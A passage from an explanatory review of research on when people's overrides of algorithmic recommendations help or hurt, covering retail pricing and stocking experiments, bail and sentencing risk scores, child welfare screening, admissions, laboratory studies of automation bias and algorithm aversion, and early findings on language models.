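| First experiment: worse half | −60% | +237% |
| Second experiment: all | −38% | −13% (could be chance) |
| Second experiment: worse half | −21% | +11% (could be chance) |
| Second experiment: better half | −51% | −32% |

Revenue fell in every row because customers bought much less at the higher prices. Across all products, most of which had no overrides, revenue and profit each fell by just under 4% in the second experiment, but neither fall was statistically significant. Zalando therefore gained nothing measurable by blocking all of its category managers' overrides, and it lost a good deal of profit on the products where those overrides looked promising.

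The 237% compares the change in profit with what the products would have earned with the overrides in place. That was evidently not much, so even a modest gain would be a large percentage of it. When Huelden and colleagues split the sample in two, one part would have made a loss. The second experiment picked out the worse half of the overrides in the same way and found a gain of only 11%, with a wide margin of error. The prediction seems to put overrides in roughly the right order, but a firm that copied the method shouldn't expect to triple its profit.

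The experiments also lasted only two weeks, which was too short to show what happened to the unsold clothes. In the first experiment the number of items sold fell by 65%, which left a lot of clothes in the warehouse. If Zalando later had to sell them at a steep discount, the gain from blocking would be smaller.

The software's ratings of overrides relied on its own forecast, so a price based on a trend missing from that forecast was unlikely to be rated as good. Huelden and colleagues attribute the good overrides to cases where guardrails stop the optimiser from choosing a price that looks good under its own forecast. The guardrails do this because a big change would be dangerous if the forecast were wrong, but a manager who knows the product can judge that the change is safe and make it. The researchers think the bad overrides come from overconfidence and especially from setting one discount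 for every country, and blocking overrides did make discounts vary more between countries. In interviews, category managers also said that they distrusted the algorithm because they couldn't see how it worked.

If this is right, the filter keeps the overrides on which the manager and the forecast agree and blocks those where they disagree most, including any where the manager has information that the forecast lacks. The first experiment suggests that such information was too rare or too weak to make up for the mistakes among the blocked overrides. But that result is an average over ordinary weeks. If something happened that was unlike anything in past seasons, the filter would block the managers who had noticed it.

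### Letting workers choose their overrides

A simpler method is to limit the number of overrides and let people decide where to use them. Hoffman and colleagues had mentioned such a cap as a possible hiring policy. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, tested one with 553 workers at a Chinese retailer that runs more than 59,000 smart vending machines. A system decided how much of each product to put in a machine. One group of workers could not change these quantities, a second could change them freely, and a third could lower them for at most two products per machine.

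Compared with no overrides, unrestricted overrides reduced stock by 1.95% but also reduced sales by 1.19%. With a limit of two overrides, stock fell by 1.28% and sales did not fall. Workers under this limit chose better products to override. The gains were largest for experienced workers, for products still in their growth stage and for products on which workers had the strongest incentives.

A cap can let through information that Zalando's filter would stop, because it doesn't rely on the system to identify good overrides. The number allowed is arbitrary, though. If a flood has closed the road to an office building, every quantity in the machine there is wrong, but the worker may correct only two. In a simulation by Zhao and colleagues, a policy adapted to the individual worker raised the probability of a sale by a further 9.1%, but they have not tried it on real machines.

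### When overrides helped, and whom

Human judgement helped most consistently with growing products, where people did best in both spare-parts experiments and the vending-machine experiment. People also did better when they concentrated on the most important decisions, either because the margin was high or because they were allowed only a limited number of overrides. They did badly when they applied one habit everywhere, as Zara's managers did with slow-moving stock and Zalando's did with a single discount for all countries. Distrust of software, which psychologists have studied in the laboratory, probably contributed to overrides at some of these companies, but a preference for an old rule would produce many of the same ones.

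Managers sometimes override a model for the sake of a third party. FM Magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes managers who used a model's recommendations to decide which products shops should stock. They overrode the model about equally often for company-owned and independent shops. Downward overrides, in which managers rejected the model's advice to stock a product, made up only 7% of overrides for company shops but 37% for independent ones. According to the managers, independent owners worried more about cash and regarded the model as a sales ploy. The article concludes that these overrides led to worse stocking decisions. Owners who can't afford a slow month might disagree, and the supplier has an interest in selling them more stock.

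All these studies measure success from the company's point of view. When Zalando blocked its managers' discounts in the second experiment, it raised the prices of those products by about 14%, and any profit from that came from its customers. Hoffman and colleagues count someone who leaves after two months as a worse hire than someone who stays for six, even if the first person leaves for a better job.

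Their measure also can't show whether the exceptions made hiring fairer. A manager who hires a red applicant may be favouring someone of his own background, which is unfair to the applicants he passes over, or he may be correcting for a test that unfairly marks down people with unusual working lives. If the recruit leaves early, the firm's records look the same in either case. Researchers who study overrides by judges and caseworkers have to take such differences into account, because a mistaken decision can put someone in jail or leave a child in danger.

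## Overrides in courts, child welfare and university admissions

A bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Call screeners at a child welfare agency decide which families to investigate, and admissions officers decide who gets a university place. Many of these people now see a computed score before they decide, and they may override it. We can't use profit to judge whether their overrides are good, and some of the evidence we could use is always missing, because nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done at home or how a rejected applicant would have done at university.

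### Outcomes that nobody sees

Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A label is the recorded outcome of a case, and the decision under study determines which cases get one. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores in court, that filling in missing outcomes with those of similar people whom the judge released ignores any private information the judge used.

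Suppose 1,000 defendants have identical records, so the software gives them all the same low score and recommends releasing them. The judge releases 800 and jails the other 200 because of something the record lacks, such as a threat against a witness. Police later arrest 80 (10%) of those she released.

The court's records can't show how many of the 200 jailed defendants would have been arrested if released. A researcher who assumes that they would have behaved like the released defendants will expect 20 arrests and conclude that the judge jailed 180 people unnecessarily. But if threats are a good warning sign, police might have arrested 120 of the 200, and following the software's recommendation would have doubled the arrest rate to 20%. If the judge is merely prejudiced, the number of arrests might be lower than 20.

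Some courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, which makes it much easier to estimate how many jailed defendants would have been arrested if released. Suppose one judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants and police arrest 10% of them, while a more lenient colleague releases 900 of a comparable 1,000 and police arrest 12%. A straight line through these two points gives an arrest rate of 14% if everyone is released, or 140 arrests. The first judge's 800 account for 80 of those, which leaves 60 among the 200 she jailed. She was right that these people were riskier than their records suggested, although the other 140 would not have been arrested.

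This method assumes that the line stays straight and that the judges receive similar defendants. Without these assumptions, researchers may be able to conclude almost nothing. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, later published in the *Review of Economic Studies*, show this with bail records from a large American city. The share of judges who did worse than the software could be anywhere from 0 to 98%, depending on whether all the detained defendants would have behaved well or all badly. Using random assignment, the researchers estimate the share at 90%, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

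### Bail judges and the software

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used differences in leniency between judges to compare their bail decisions with those of a learned model. By law, judges in that setting were to consider only whether a defendant would flee or commit a new offence, so their official aim was the same as the model's. In simulations, the model could cut crime, which here mostly meant failing to turn up in court, by up to 24.7%, or cut the number of people in jail by up to 41.9%.

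According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review, the judges gave too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people whose latest offence was minor and jailing low-risk people whose latest charge was serious. Strict judges jailed extra defendants from across the whole range of risk, rather than just the next most dangerous. A second model, which Kleinberg and colleagues trained to imitate the judges, did better than the judges did, so the judges' departures from their own usual pattern did more harm than good on average.

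In later, more cautious work on the same data, Ashesh Rambachan made weaker assumptions about what the judges wanted and estimated that at least 20% of them made systematic mistakes in predicting risk. In his analysis, automating those judges' decisions where they erred was a clear improvement. Whether automating every decision would help depended on how one weighed jailing people against the harm they might do if released.

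Kleinberg and colleagues simulated software that decides alone. Angelova and colleagues studied the more common arrangement, in which judges see the software's recommendation and can reject it. Their data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges jailed 12% of the defendants the software recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

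A lenient judge will normally see more misconduct than a strict one even if both are equally good at spotting risk. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the software at her own release rate:

ΔM = (misconduct rate among the people she released) − (misconduct rate if the software had chosen the same number of people to release)

Misconduct means missing a court date or being arrested again. If a judge overrides the software only because she wants to release more people, she will still follow its ranking and ΔM will be zero. ΔM differs from zero only if she ranks defendants differently. A positive ΔM means her ranking is worse than the software's.

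On average, ΔM was 2.4 percentage points, or about 15% of the overall misconduct rate. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the software, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release, though the margin of error on that figure is wide.

Angelova and colleagues also estimate that releasing everyone would have lowered the misconduct rate from 15.9% to 14.7%. Both figures are rates among released people. The judges released 83% of defendants, so their decisions led to misconduct by about 13 of every 100 defendants. Releasing everyone would have raised that number to nearly 15, with slightly more missed hearings and new arrests, but no one would have been in jail awaiting trial. Choosing between those results takes judgement about how much jail harms a defendant and how much an offence harms a victim.

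### The judges who did better

The successful tenth of judges shows that a person with a recommendation can do better than the recommendation alone. These judges are hard to identify because the estimates for individuals are noisy. To study what distinguishes them, Angelova and colleagues had to use a looser group of every judge whose estimated chance of doing worse than the software was below 90%.

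These judges overrode the software about as often as their colleagues. They had similar experience and politics, and they treated the facts that the software also used, such as prior arrests, in much the same way. Former police officers were less likely to be among them. Otherwise the differences were in how they used private information:

- The weaker judges were less likely to release people who had no telephone number or an address in another state, although neither fact predicted much. They were more likely to release people accused of violence against an adult, which did predict misconduct.
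- They set monetary bail about 10 percentage points more often for defendants with the same risk score. The better judges more often ordered supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems.
- After a case in which some other defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' rate barely moved.

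Angelova and colleagues also asked the judges what mattered to them when they set monetary bail. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the study, reports that the less accurate judges gave more importance to demographic factors, including race, while the more accurate judges gave more to drug use and whether the defendant could afford to pay. The more accurate judges also tended to leave smaller racial gaps between equally risky defendants than the software did.

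A court couldn't easily act on this by giving discretion only to its best judges, since it can't identify them reliably. A uniform limit on exceptions would restrict the best judges too. The court might do better to teach all its judges which facts in a report deserve attention, as Angelova and colleagues suggest.

The finding that most judges do worse than the algorithm may also not hold for other tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the first randomised field trial of a risk score with real judges, which covered 1,891 cases and tested the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used American tool. Judges who saw the score followed its recommendations 70% of the time, but they made about as many errors as judges who didn't see it. The tool alone did worse than judges alone because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would not have reoffended.

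### When judges want something else

In the early 2000s, Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines for nonviolent felonies to keep low-risk offenders out of jail and prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared offenders whose scores fell just either side of the cut-off for recommending an alternative punishment. Those who just qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The scores therefore influenced judges, but fewer than half of the offenders recommended for an alternative got one. Incarceration did not fall overall, and Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

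Age is a large part of the explanation. Young people reoffend more often, so being young raises a defendant's risk score. Judges have traditionally been more lenient with young defendants because they consider them less to blame. After Virginia introduced the scores, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to that of older ones. In Stevenson and Doleac's simulation, this relative increase would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation.

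These overrides seem to reflect a disagreement about what a sentence is for, though they would count as mistakes if judged only by reoffending. The software had no information on that question because its designers built it only to predict. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that Kleinberg and colleagues, among others, overestimated how badly judges predict because they counted similar disagreements as errors. A judge who is reluctant to jail a teenager at sentencing may be just as reluctant at a bail hearing, regardless of what she is legally allowed to consider.

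That is a serious objection to the bail studies, but Angelova and colleagues' results hold up fairly well against it. If the weaker judges had simply been more lenient with young defendants, they should have looked much better when the researchers compared only defendants of similar age, but they didn't. At least 74% of judges still did worse than the software when the researchers split the cases by age, race, education or severity of charge.

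Stevenson and Doleac found no sign that the scores had widened racial gaps across Virginia, though they couldn't rule out a moderate increase in black defendants' sentences. The gap did grow in the courts that responded most to the scores. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were also more willing to be lenient with a high-scoring white defendant than with a black defendant who had the same score.

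*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2019 study by Alex Albright of a Kentucky bail reform that used risk scores to set a recommended default. Judges replaced the default with harsher conditions more often for black defendants than for comparable white ones, which widened the racial gap in pretrial detention.

### Call screeners in Allegheny County

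In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a score, based on public records, that predicts how likely the child is to end up in care. For a period, a software fault caused the tool to calculate some scores from wrong inputs. In a 2020 study, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova used this fault to examine whether screeners could tell when a score was wrong.

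Lee and colleagues report that screeners were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score misstated the risk, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval. This is good evidence against simple automation bias. The design also avoids much of the selective labels problem, because the researchers could compare the displayed score with a correctly calculated one without knowing what happened to the child.

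The screeners partly compensated for a faulty calculation, but they may not have caught every wrong score. The study also can't show whether they would notice if a correctly calculated score were a poor guide, for example because the county has more records on poor families, who use more public services.

In 2022, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues studied racial disparities in the same county's investigations. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, the gap between the rates at which the county investigated reports about black and white children would have been 20% if the tool had decided alone, but was 9% with the screeners' decisions. The screeners narrowed the gap by considering each case as a whole.

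The county objected that the comparison with full automation was hypothetical, since screeners could always override the tool. That is true, but it is still the natural way to find out what the screeners contribute. Cheng's team later repeated the analysis with updated data from the county and reached the same main conclusion.

A more difficult objection is that a smaller gap isn't necessarily better. If the score is too high for black families because neighbours and teachers report them more readily, the screeners spared some of them a needless investigation. But if some of those children were in more danger, the screeners left them without protection. The selective labels problem applies here too, because the county learns much less about the families it doesn't investigate.

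### Two scores for one applicant

University admissions have no agreed right answer, so a university that wants good musicians, future engineers and a mixed class can't check afterwards whether it admitted the correct people. Lee and colleagues therefore asked whether admissions officers would decide differently about the same applicant if they saw a different but equally defensible score.

Researchers worked with a highly selective American university that no longer required standardised tests. They built two models to predict admission from past decisions, one trained on a single year's applicants and the other on two years'. The models were about equally accurate overall, but they gave different scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, to 73% of the 19,545 applicants. Admissions officers saw only one of the two scores for each applicant, chosen at random.

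Among the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed, admission was 0.42 percentage points more likely when officers saw the higher score, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Lee and colleagues conclude that the choice of model had little effect on officers' decisions.

The result is less reassuring than it sounds, because so few applicants get in. About 4% of these applicants received an offer when officers saw the lower score. The margin of error allows for an effect of up to about one percentage point, which would raise an applicant's chances by a quarter. The study shows that officers don't follow the score closely, but it doesn't rule out an arbitrary effect large enough to matter to a rejected applicant.

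In the published breakdown by size of disagreement, the signs are reversed for the half of the cases where the first model gave the higher score. With the signs corrected, applicants whose two scores were three points apart got in about 4% of the time if officers saw the higher score and 1.6% if they saw the lower. At a difference of five points, officers made fewer offers when they saw the higher score. Lee and colleagues' conclusion that there is no consistent trend still holds, but the breakdown is too erratic to be strong evidence that officers ignore large differences.

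The experiment also can't show whether officers were unaffected because they considered the score and sensibly discounted it or because they hardly looked at it. The university wanted the scores to point officers to strong applicants in piles they didn't have time to read, but an officer who ignores a misleading score may ignore a useful one too.

### Why the settings differ

When child welfare call screeners overrode a faulty tool, they partly corrected its errors and narrowed a racial gap, while overrides by judges in Kentucky and parts of Virginia widened a racial gap. No study has varied the conditions one at a time, so explanations for the difference are tentative.

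The most important explanation is probably access to information. A call screener speaks to the person making the report and can look up the family's history, so she may already know something that contradicts a wrong score. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing. The hearing lasted less than five minutes, and the judge typically asked the defendant nothing. Much of a judge's private information therefore came from a few extra lines on a form. But the better judges worked from the same forms, so access to information can't be the whole explanation.

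Heavy workloads presumably make it harder to examine a case, but the evidence doesn't show that they make people defer to a score. The admissions officers had more applications than before, many without test scores, and they still didn't follow the number on the screen. Ignoring a score saves time just as following it does. The university also presented its score as a rough guide to where to look first, whereas the bail software recommended a decision.

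Judges get lopsided feedback because of the selective labels problem. A judge may hear when someone she released commits a violent crime, but she will never hear that someone she jailed would have gone to work and come back for trial. A judge who learns from this feedback will tend to conclude that she should have been stricter, which fits the weaker judges' reaction to a crime by a stranger.

Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that they face worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for jailing someone who wouldn't have. A risk score can offset this by giving judges evidence to cite in defence of their decisions. Virginia introduced a separate score for sex offenders that could only authorise longer sentences, yet their sentences fell overall, perhaps because a low score protected lenient judges from blame.

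Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* found more direct evidence by comparing cases in which bail judges received a recommendation with cases in which they didn't. Lenient recommendations raised the number of lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30–40%. A draft by Albright (2024) put the increase at 50% and attributed it to "reputational cover", meaning that a visible mistake does less harm to a judge's reputation if the software recommended the decision. If judges use that cover more for white defendants than for black ones, a neutral recommendation could widen a racial gap, though this is only one possible reading of what happened in Kentucky.

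Holding judges more strictly to account doesn't seem to be enough to correct this. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied bail judges facing competitive elections. Just before the vote, these judges became much more likely to follow the software's advice to detain high-risk defendants. They soon returned to their earlier behaviour, and misconduct rates hardly changed.

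## Laboratory experiments on how people use machine advice

A psychologist running an experiment knows the right answer to every case, unlike a court. She can also decide how often the system is wrong and show its advice to only half the participants. These experiments have found that people follow wrong advice and reject right advice, and that the same person can easily do both. Most participants are students or online workers who spend an hour or less on the task and lose little if they answer wrongly.

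### Formulas and experts

Psychologists compared experts with formulas long before big-data systems existed. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl collected about twenty studies of predictions such as whether a student would get good grades or a parolee would reoffend. The expert considered the whole case, while the formula added up a few recorded facts with fixed weights. The formula did at least as well in nearly every study. William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 such comparisons in 2000 and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas were clearly better in a third to a half of the studies, and experts in 6 to 16%.

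Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that a formula could predict outcomes better than experts even if it gave every fact the same weight, provided that somebody had picked relevant facts and knew whether each one should raise or lower the prediction. For example, an employer could put an applicant's test score, experience and references on the same scale and add them up, which would at least score applicants consistently.

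These comparisons do not test the choice of aim. Somebody had already chosen reoffending or grades as the outcome to predict, so an expert with another aim, like the Virginia judges who were lenient with young defendants, would have scored badly.

The comparisons also provide little evidence about rare facts outside the data. In Meehl's example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but then we learn that he has just broken his leg. We should ignore the formula, which leaves out broken legs because they are so rare. Meehl worried that experts would find such exceptions too often. Suppose a formula is right in 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and ten of its errors are due to rare facts like the broken leg. An expert spots all ten, but she also overrides the formula in 100 ordinary cases, which she picks no better than chance. The formula would have been right in about 81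 of those, so she corrects 29 errors in total but introduces 81, and ends up with 748 right answers instead of 800.

### Following a system that is wrong

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the best-known experiment on automation bias. It compared participants in a simple flight simulator who had an automated aid with others who had only the instruments. The participants were 80 student volunteers, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000). The aid monitored the aircraft's systems, announced events that needed a response and recommended what to do. It was very reliable but not perfect, whereas the instruments were always right and visible to everyone.

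When the aid failed to flag an event, people who had the aid missed it about 41% of the time, compared with about 3% for people without the aid. People with the aid also followed wrong recommendations that contradicted both their training and the instruments. Researchers call the missed events omission errors and the wrong actions commission errors. A claims handler makes an omission error if she overlooks a suspicious claim because the software didn't flag it, and a commission error if she rejects an honest claim because the software flagged it.

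*Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a report on related work, concludes that the omission errors came from having the aid and not from general complacency. It also found that the aid modestly improved performance on the events it handled correctly, so the overall effect depends on how often the aid fails. Suppose that people respond to 99% of the events an aid announces (an invented figure), to 59% of those it doesn't, and to 97% if they have no aid. If r is the share of events the aid announces, they do better with it only if

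0.99r + 0.59(1 − r) > 0.97,

which means that r must be above 0.95. An aid that announces 90% of events would leave its users worse off than no aid at all, and a company that tested the aid by itself would never find out.

Professionals make these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested airline pilots and found that making them accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors, though careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel accountable. Pilots also tended to remember seeing signs of a problem that weren't there. A reviewer's sincere statement that she checked a case is therefore weak evidence that she did.

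Adding a second person may not help either. In another experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews made both omission and commission errors as often as people working alone. Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. This makes sense because a trained person can question a machine's recommendation, but has none to question when the machine fails to flag a problem.

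Experience offers some protection against wrong advice. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from artificial intelligence. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated about 20% correctly and the most experienced about 46%.

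### Rejecting a system that is right

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey coined the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015. In some of their experiments, participants received admissions data on business students and bet on whether a statistical model or a person would better predict the students' success. Some participants first watched the model make forecasts, which contained errors, but smaller ones than the person's. They were less likely to bet on the model than participants who hadn't watched it, even if they had seen it outperform the person, and this cost them money.

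In later experiments by the same researchers, people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, and the size of the adjustment allowed hardly mattered. A firm may therefore be able to get its staff to accept a system by giving them very little discretion, but their acceptance doesn't show that their adjustments improve anything.

Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found the opposite of aversion in 2019 and called it algorithm appreciation. Their participants made an estimate, such as a person's weight from a photograph, then received advice and could revise their answer. The measure was how far they moved towards the advice:

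weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first estimates 70 kg, receives advice of 80 kg and settles on 76 kg has moved 60% of the way towards the advice, giving it a weight of 0.6. Participants gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people. The preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did, which reduced their accuracy.

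### Which error to expect

Differences in what the participants saw explain part of the contradiction. Dietvorst and colleagues showed people the model's mistakes, while Logg and colleagues mostly didn't, so participants in the Logg experiments had no particular reason to lose faith in the algorithm. In the flight simulator, people could discover the aid's mistakes only by checking the instruments, and having the aid gave them a reason not to check. We should therefore expect aversion where a system's errors are obvious, as when a forecast turns out badly wrong a week later, and automation bias where people have to look for the errors to find them.

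What the person would do without the system also matters. The students in the simulator had other tasks to attend to and no established way of flying. Zara's country managers were also busy, but they could go back to their old pricing rule.

Automation bias and algorithm aversion can come from the same habit. Someone who always moves halfway towards the advice will move too far when it is bad, which an experimenter will report as automation bias, and not far enough when it is good, which an experimenter will report as algorithm aversion. Experts seem to differ from novices partly in moving less, which helped the radiologists who were given wrong suggestions and hurt the forecasters who were given right ones. A company that wants better decisions has to get its staff to tell good advice from bad, and raising or lowering their general trust in the system won't do that.

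### Risk scores and race

People seem to be poor at making that distinction. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) had 554 American online workers predict whether defendants would miss a court date or be arrested again if released before trial. Each worker read 25 short profiles, and some also saw a risk score. The defendants were real people whom courts had released, so Green and Chen knew the actual outcomes.

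The grade for each prediction was 1 minus the squared error, so a prediction of 30% risk for someone who then behaved well earned 1 − 0.3², or 0.91. Participants averaged 0.756 without the software's risk score and 0.786 with it, while the software alone averaged 0.807. Of the defendants who went on to behave well, participants wrongly rated 17.7% as high-risk without the risk score and 14.8% with it, while the software wrongly rated 10.1% as high-risk. Participants who were more confident in their predictions did slightly worse, and their opinions of the software's accuracy were unrelated to its accuracy on the cases they saw. *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) reports a second experiment, in which people again didn't rely on a risk score more when it performed better.

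The score's influence also depended on the defendant's race. When the score was higher than the average prediction of people who hadn't seen it, participants gave it a weight of 0.68 for black defendants and 0.54 for white ones. When it was lower, the weight was about 0.6 for both. Participants' predictions also exceeded the score more often for black defendants (30% of the time) than for white ones (22%). Participants seem to have partly double-counted prior arrests and convictions, since they raised their predictions for people who had more of them, even though the score already included them.

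This is good evidence of a bias in how people use scores, but the effect was small. Where the score was higher than the unaided predictions, it raised predictions by 7.5 percentage points on average for black defendants and 6.3 for white ones. The score also improved accuracy and reduced false alarms for both groups. It closed about the same share of the gap between unaided participants and the software for each group. The experiment therefore doesn't show that black defendants would have been better off if nobody had seen a score.

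Predicting risk is only part of a bail decision, and a score might also change how much people care about risk. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, point out that better predictions needn't improve decisions if people then neglect other aims. *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, a NeurIPS summary of a talk on these experiments, reports that people who saw risk scores became more averse to risk. A judge can see that a defendant has a 30% risk of missing court, but she gets no similar figure for how a month in jail would affect him. In Simon's terms, software meant to supply only a factual premise may also change the value premises.

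### Recruiters with better and worse systems

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* reports the experiment that bears most directly on Athey and colleagues' model. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 applications each for a software job and decide whom to interview. He told them to judge only mathematical ability, which he could check because the applications came from an international survey that had tested people's skills. The recruiters earned a bonus for accuracy. One group had no system, and the others had systems of different quality and knew how accurate those systems were.

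The table adds the estimated effect of each system to the average for recruiters without one.

| System | System's own accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application | Recommendations followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% | 20 | – |
| Weaker | 75% | 75% | 30 | 53% |
| Better | 85% | 74% | 19 | 74% |
| Near-perfect | over 99% | 85% | 19 | 85% |

Recruiters with the better system spent much less time on each application than those with the weaker one, as Dell'Acqua predicted, but about as long as recruiters with no system. The better system therefore doesn't seem to have made recruiters less attentive. The weaker one made them work harder, perhaps because they felt they had to check it. The effort model doesn't predict this. Recruiters in all the groups clicked to open parts of an application about equally often.

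The claim that people decided less accurately with the better system is also weakly supported. The difference in correct decisions was one percentage point and could easily be due to chance. On a second measure, which also accounted for recruiters' confidence, the difference was borderline statistically significant. Collins (2024) adds in *Human-AI collaboration* that the instructions described the two systems in different words as well as different numbers. Recruiters read that one had performed "very well" and the other "well", so we can't tell whether they reacted to the words or the numbers.

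Collins thinks the more important result is that recruiters with an 85% accurate system were right only 74% of the time, and would have done better to follow it blindly. The averages in the table allow a rough reconstruction. Out of 100 applications, the better system was wrong about 15, and recruiters corrected about 8 of those. It was right about 85, and they spoiled about 18. (The same calculation implies that recruiters with the weaker system caught nearly all of its errors, which is hard to believe, so nobody should lean on the exact figures.)

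Collins concludes that firms should take recruiters out of simple prediction tasks like this one. That seems right for predicting a maths score, but the argument is weaker for hiring in general, where somebody also has to decide how much mathematics matters.

As with the radiologists and forecasters, experience had mixed effects. Experienced recruiters gained less than inexperienced ones from the near-perfect system, but more from the weaker one.

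### When a person and a system beat the better of the two

A single experiment may use an unusual task or system. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people, the system, and the two together performed. The paper reports the results in Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations so that researchers can compare different tasks.

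| Comparison | Effect (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Together, against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Together, against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| – tasks that involve deciding | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| – tasks that involve creating something | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| – where people were better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| – where the system was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

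People usually did better with a system's help than alone, but when the system was better than they were, involving them usually made the results worse. Combining the two worked significantly better on creative tasks than on decisions, but the gain on creative tasks could be due to chance, since it rests on only 34 results.

The last two rows matter most for a company designing a review process. One study that Vaccaro and colleagues describe used the same design for several tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the system 73% and the two together 69%. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time, the system 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. This fits the spare-parts merchants' success with new products.

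The comparison is slightly unfair to the combinations, because the person or machine that scores higher in a small experiment has probably been a little lucky. That could hardly explain a loss as large as 0.54. A more serious limitation is that most of these experiments counted all errors equally. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that it can be worth keeping a person who lowers average accuracy but prevents a few disastrous mistakes.

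In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the system's output, much as Zara's managers did. Only three experiments divided the task in advance and gave each part to the person or the system, whichever was better at it. Their average result was positive (0.22) but far too uncertain to rely on. Showing people the system's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average, which weakens the case for offering explanations as a safeguard, as many companies do.

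### Language models

Nearly all of these experiments predate the wide use of large language models, which write text and can argue for their answers. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 758 consultants. GPT-4 made consultants faster and improved their work on tasks it could do well, but those who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to solve a business problem chosen because the model tended to get it wrong. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell’Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026), staff at Procter & Gamble developed product ideas, and one person with a model did about as well as two people without one. Both experiments mainly compare people who had a model with people who didn't, so they don't show whether people improved on what the model would have produced alone.

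In a study first released in 2025, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave about 1,300 members of the public descriptions of medical problems. Language models working alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people using whatever they would normally use at home. Automation bias can't be the main explanation, since these people's answers were so different from those the models gave alone. Some left out important details when they described the problem, and others missed the right suggestion when the model made it.

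In 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave diagnostic advice from a language model to 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in using artificial intelligence. Doctors whose advice contained deliberate mistakes in half of the cases scored about 73% on average, compared with 85% for those who received the unaltered advice.

The older pattern mostly holds for language models. They help people with writing and ideas, but people who use them for decisions can still do worse than the model alone or accept its mistakes. These experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, however, and the business problem that GPT-4 failed to solve may well be easy for a model from 2026. If Vaccaro and colleagues' result carries over, better models should make combining people and models less useful for decisions, because there will be fewer tasks that people do better alone. Few experiments have yet tested this prediction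 on current models.

### What an hour in the laboratory leaves out

Online workers are cheap to recruit, but they know less about defendants than a bail judge does and don't have to answer for what happens. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis* (2021) notes that participants in these experiments aren't experts and only make predictions, whereas judges make decisions. It still treats the participants' accuracy as a possible benchmark for experts. That is reasonable for prediction, but participants whose answers don't affect a real defendant can't show how a judge would weigh that defendant's liberty.

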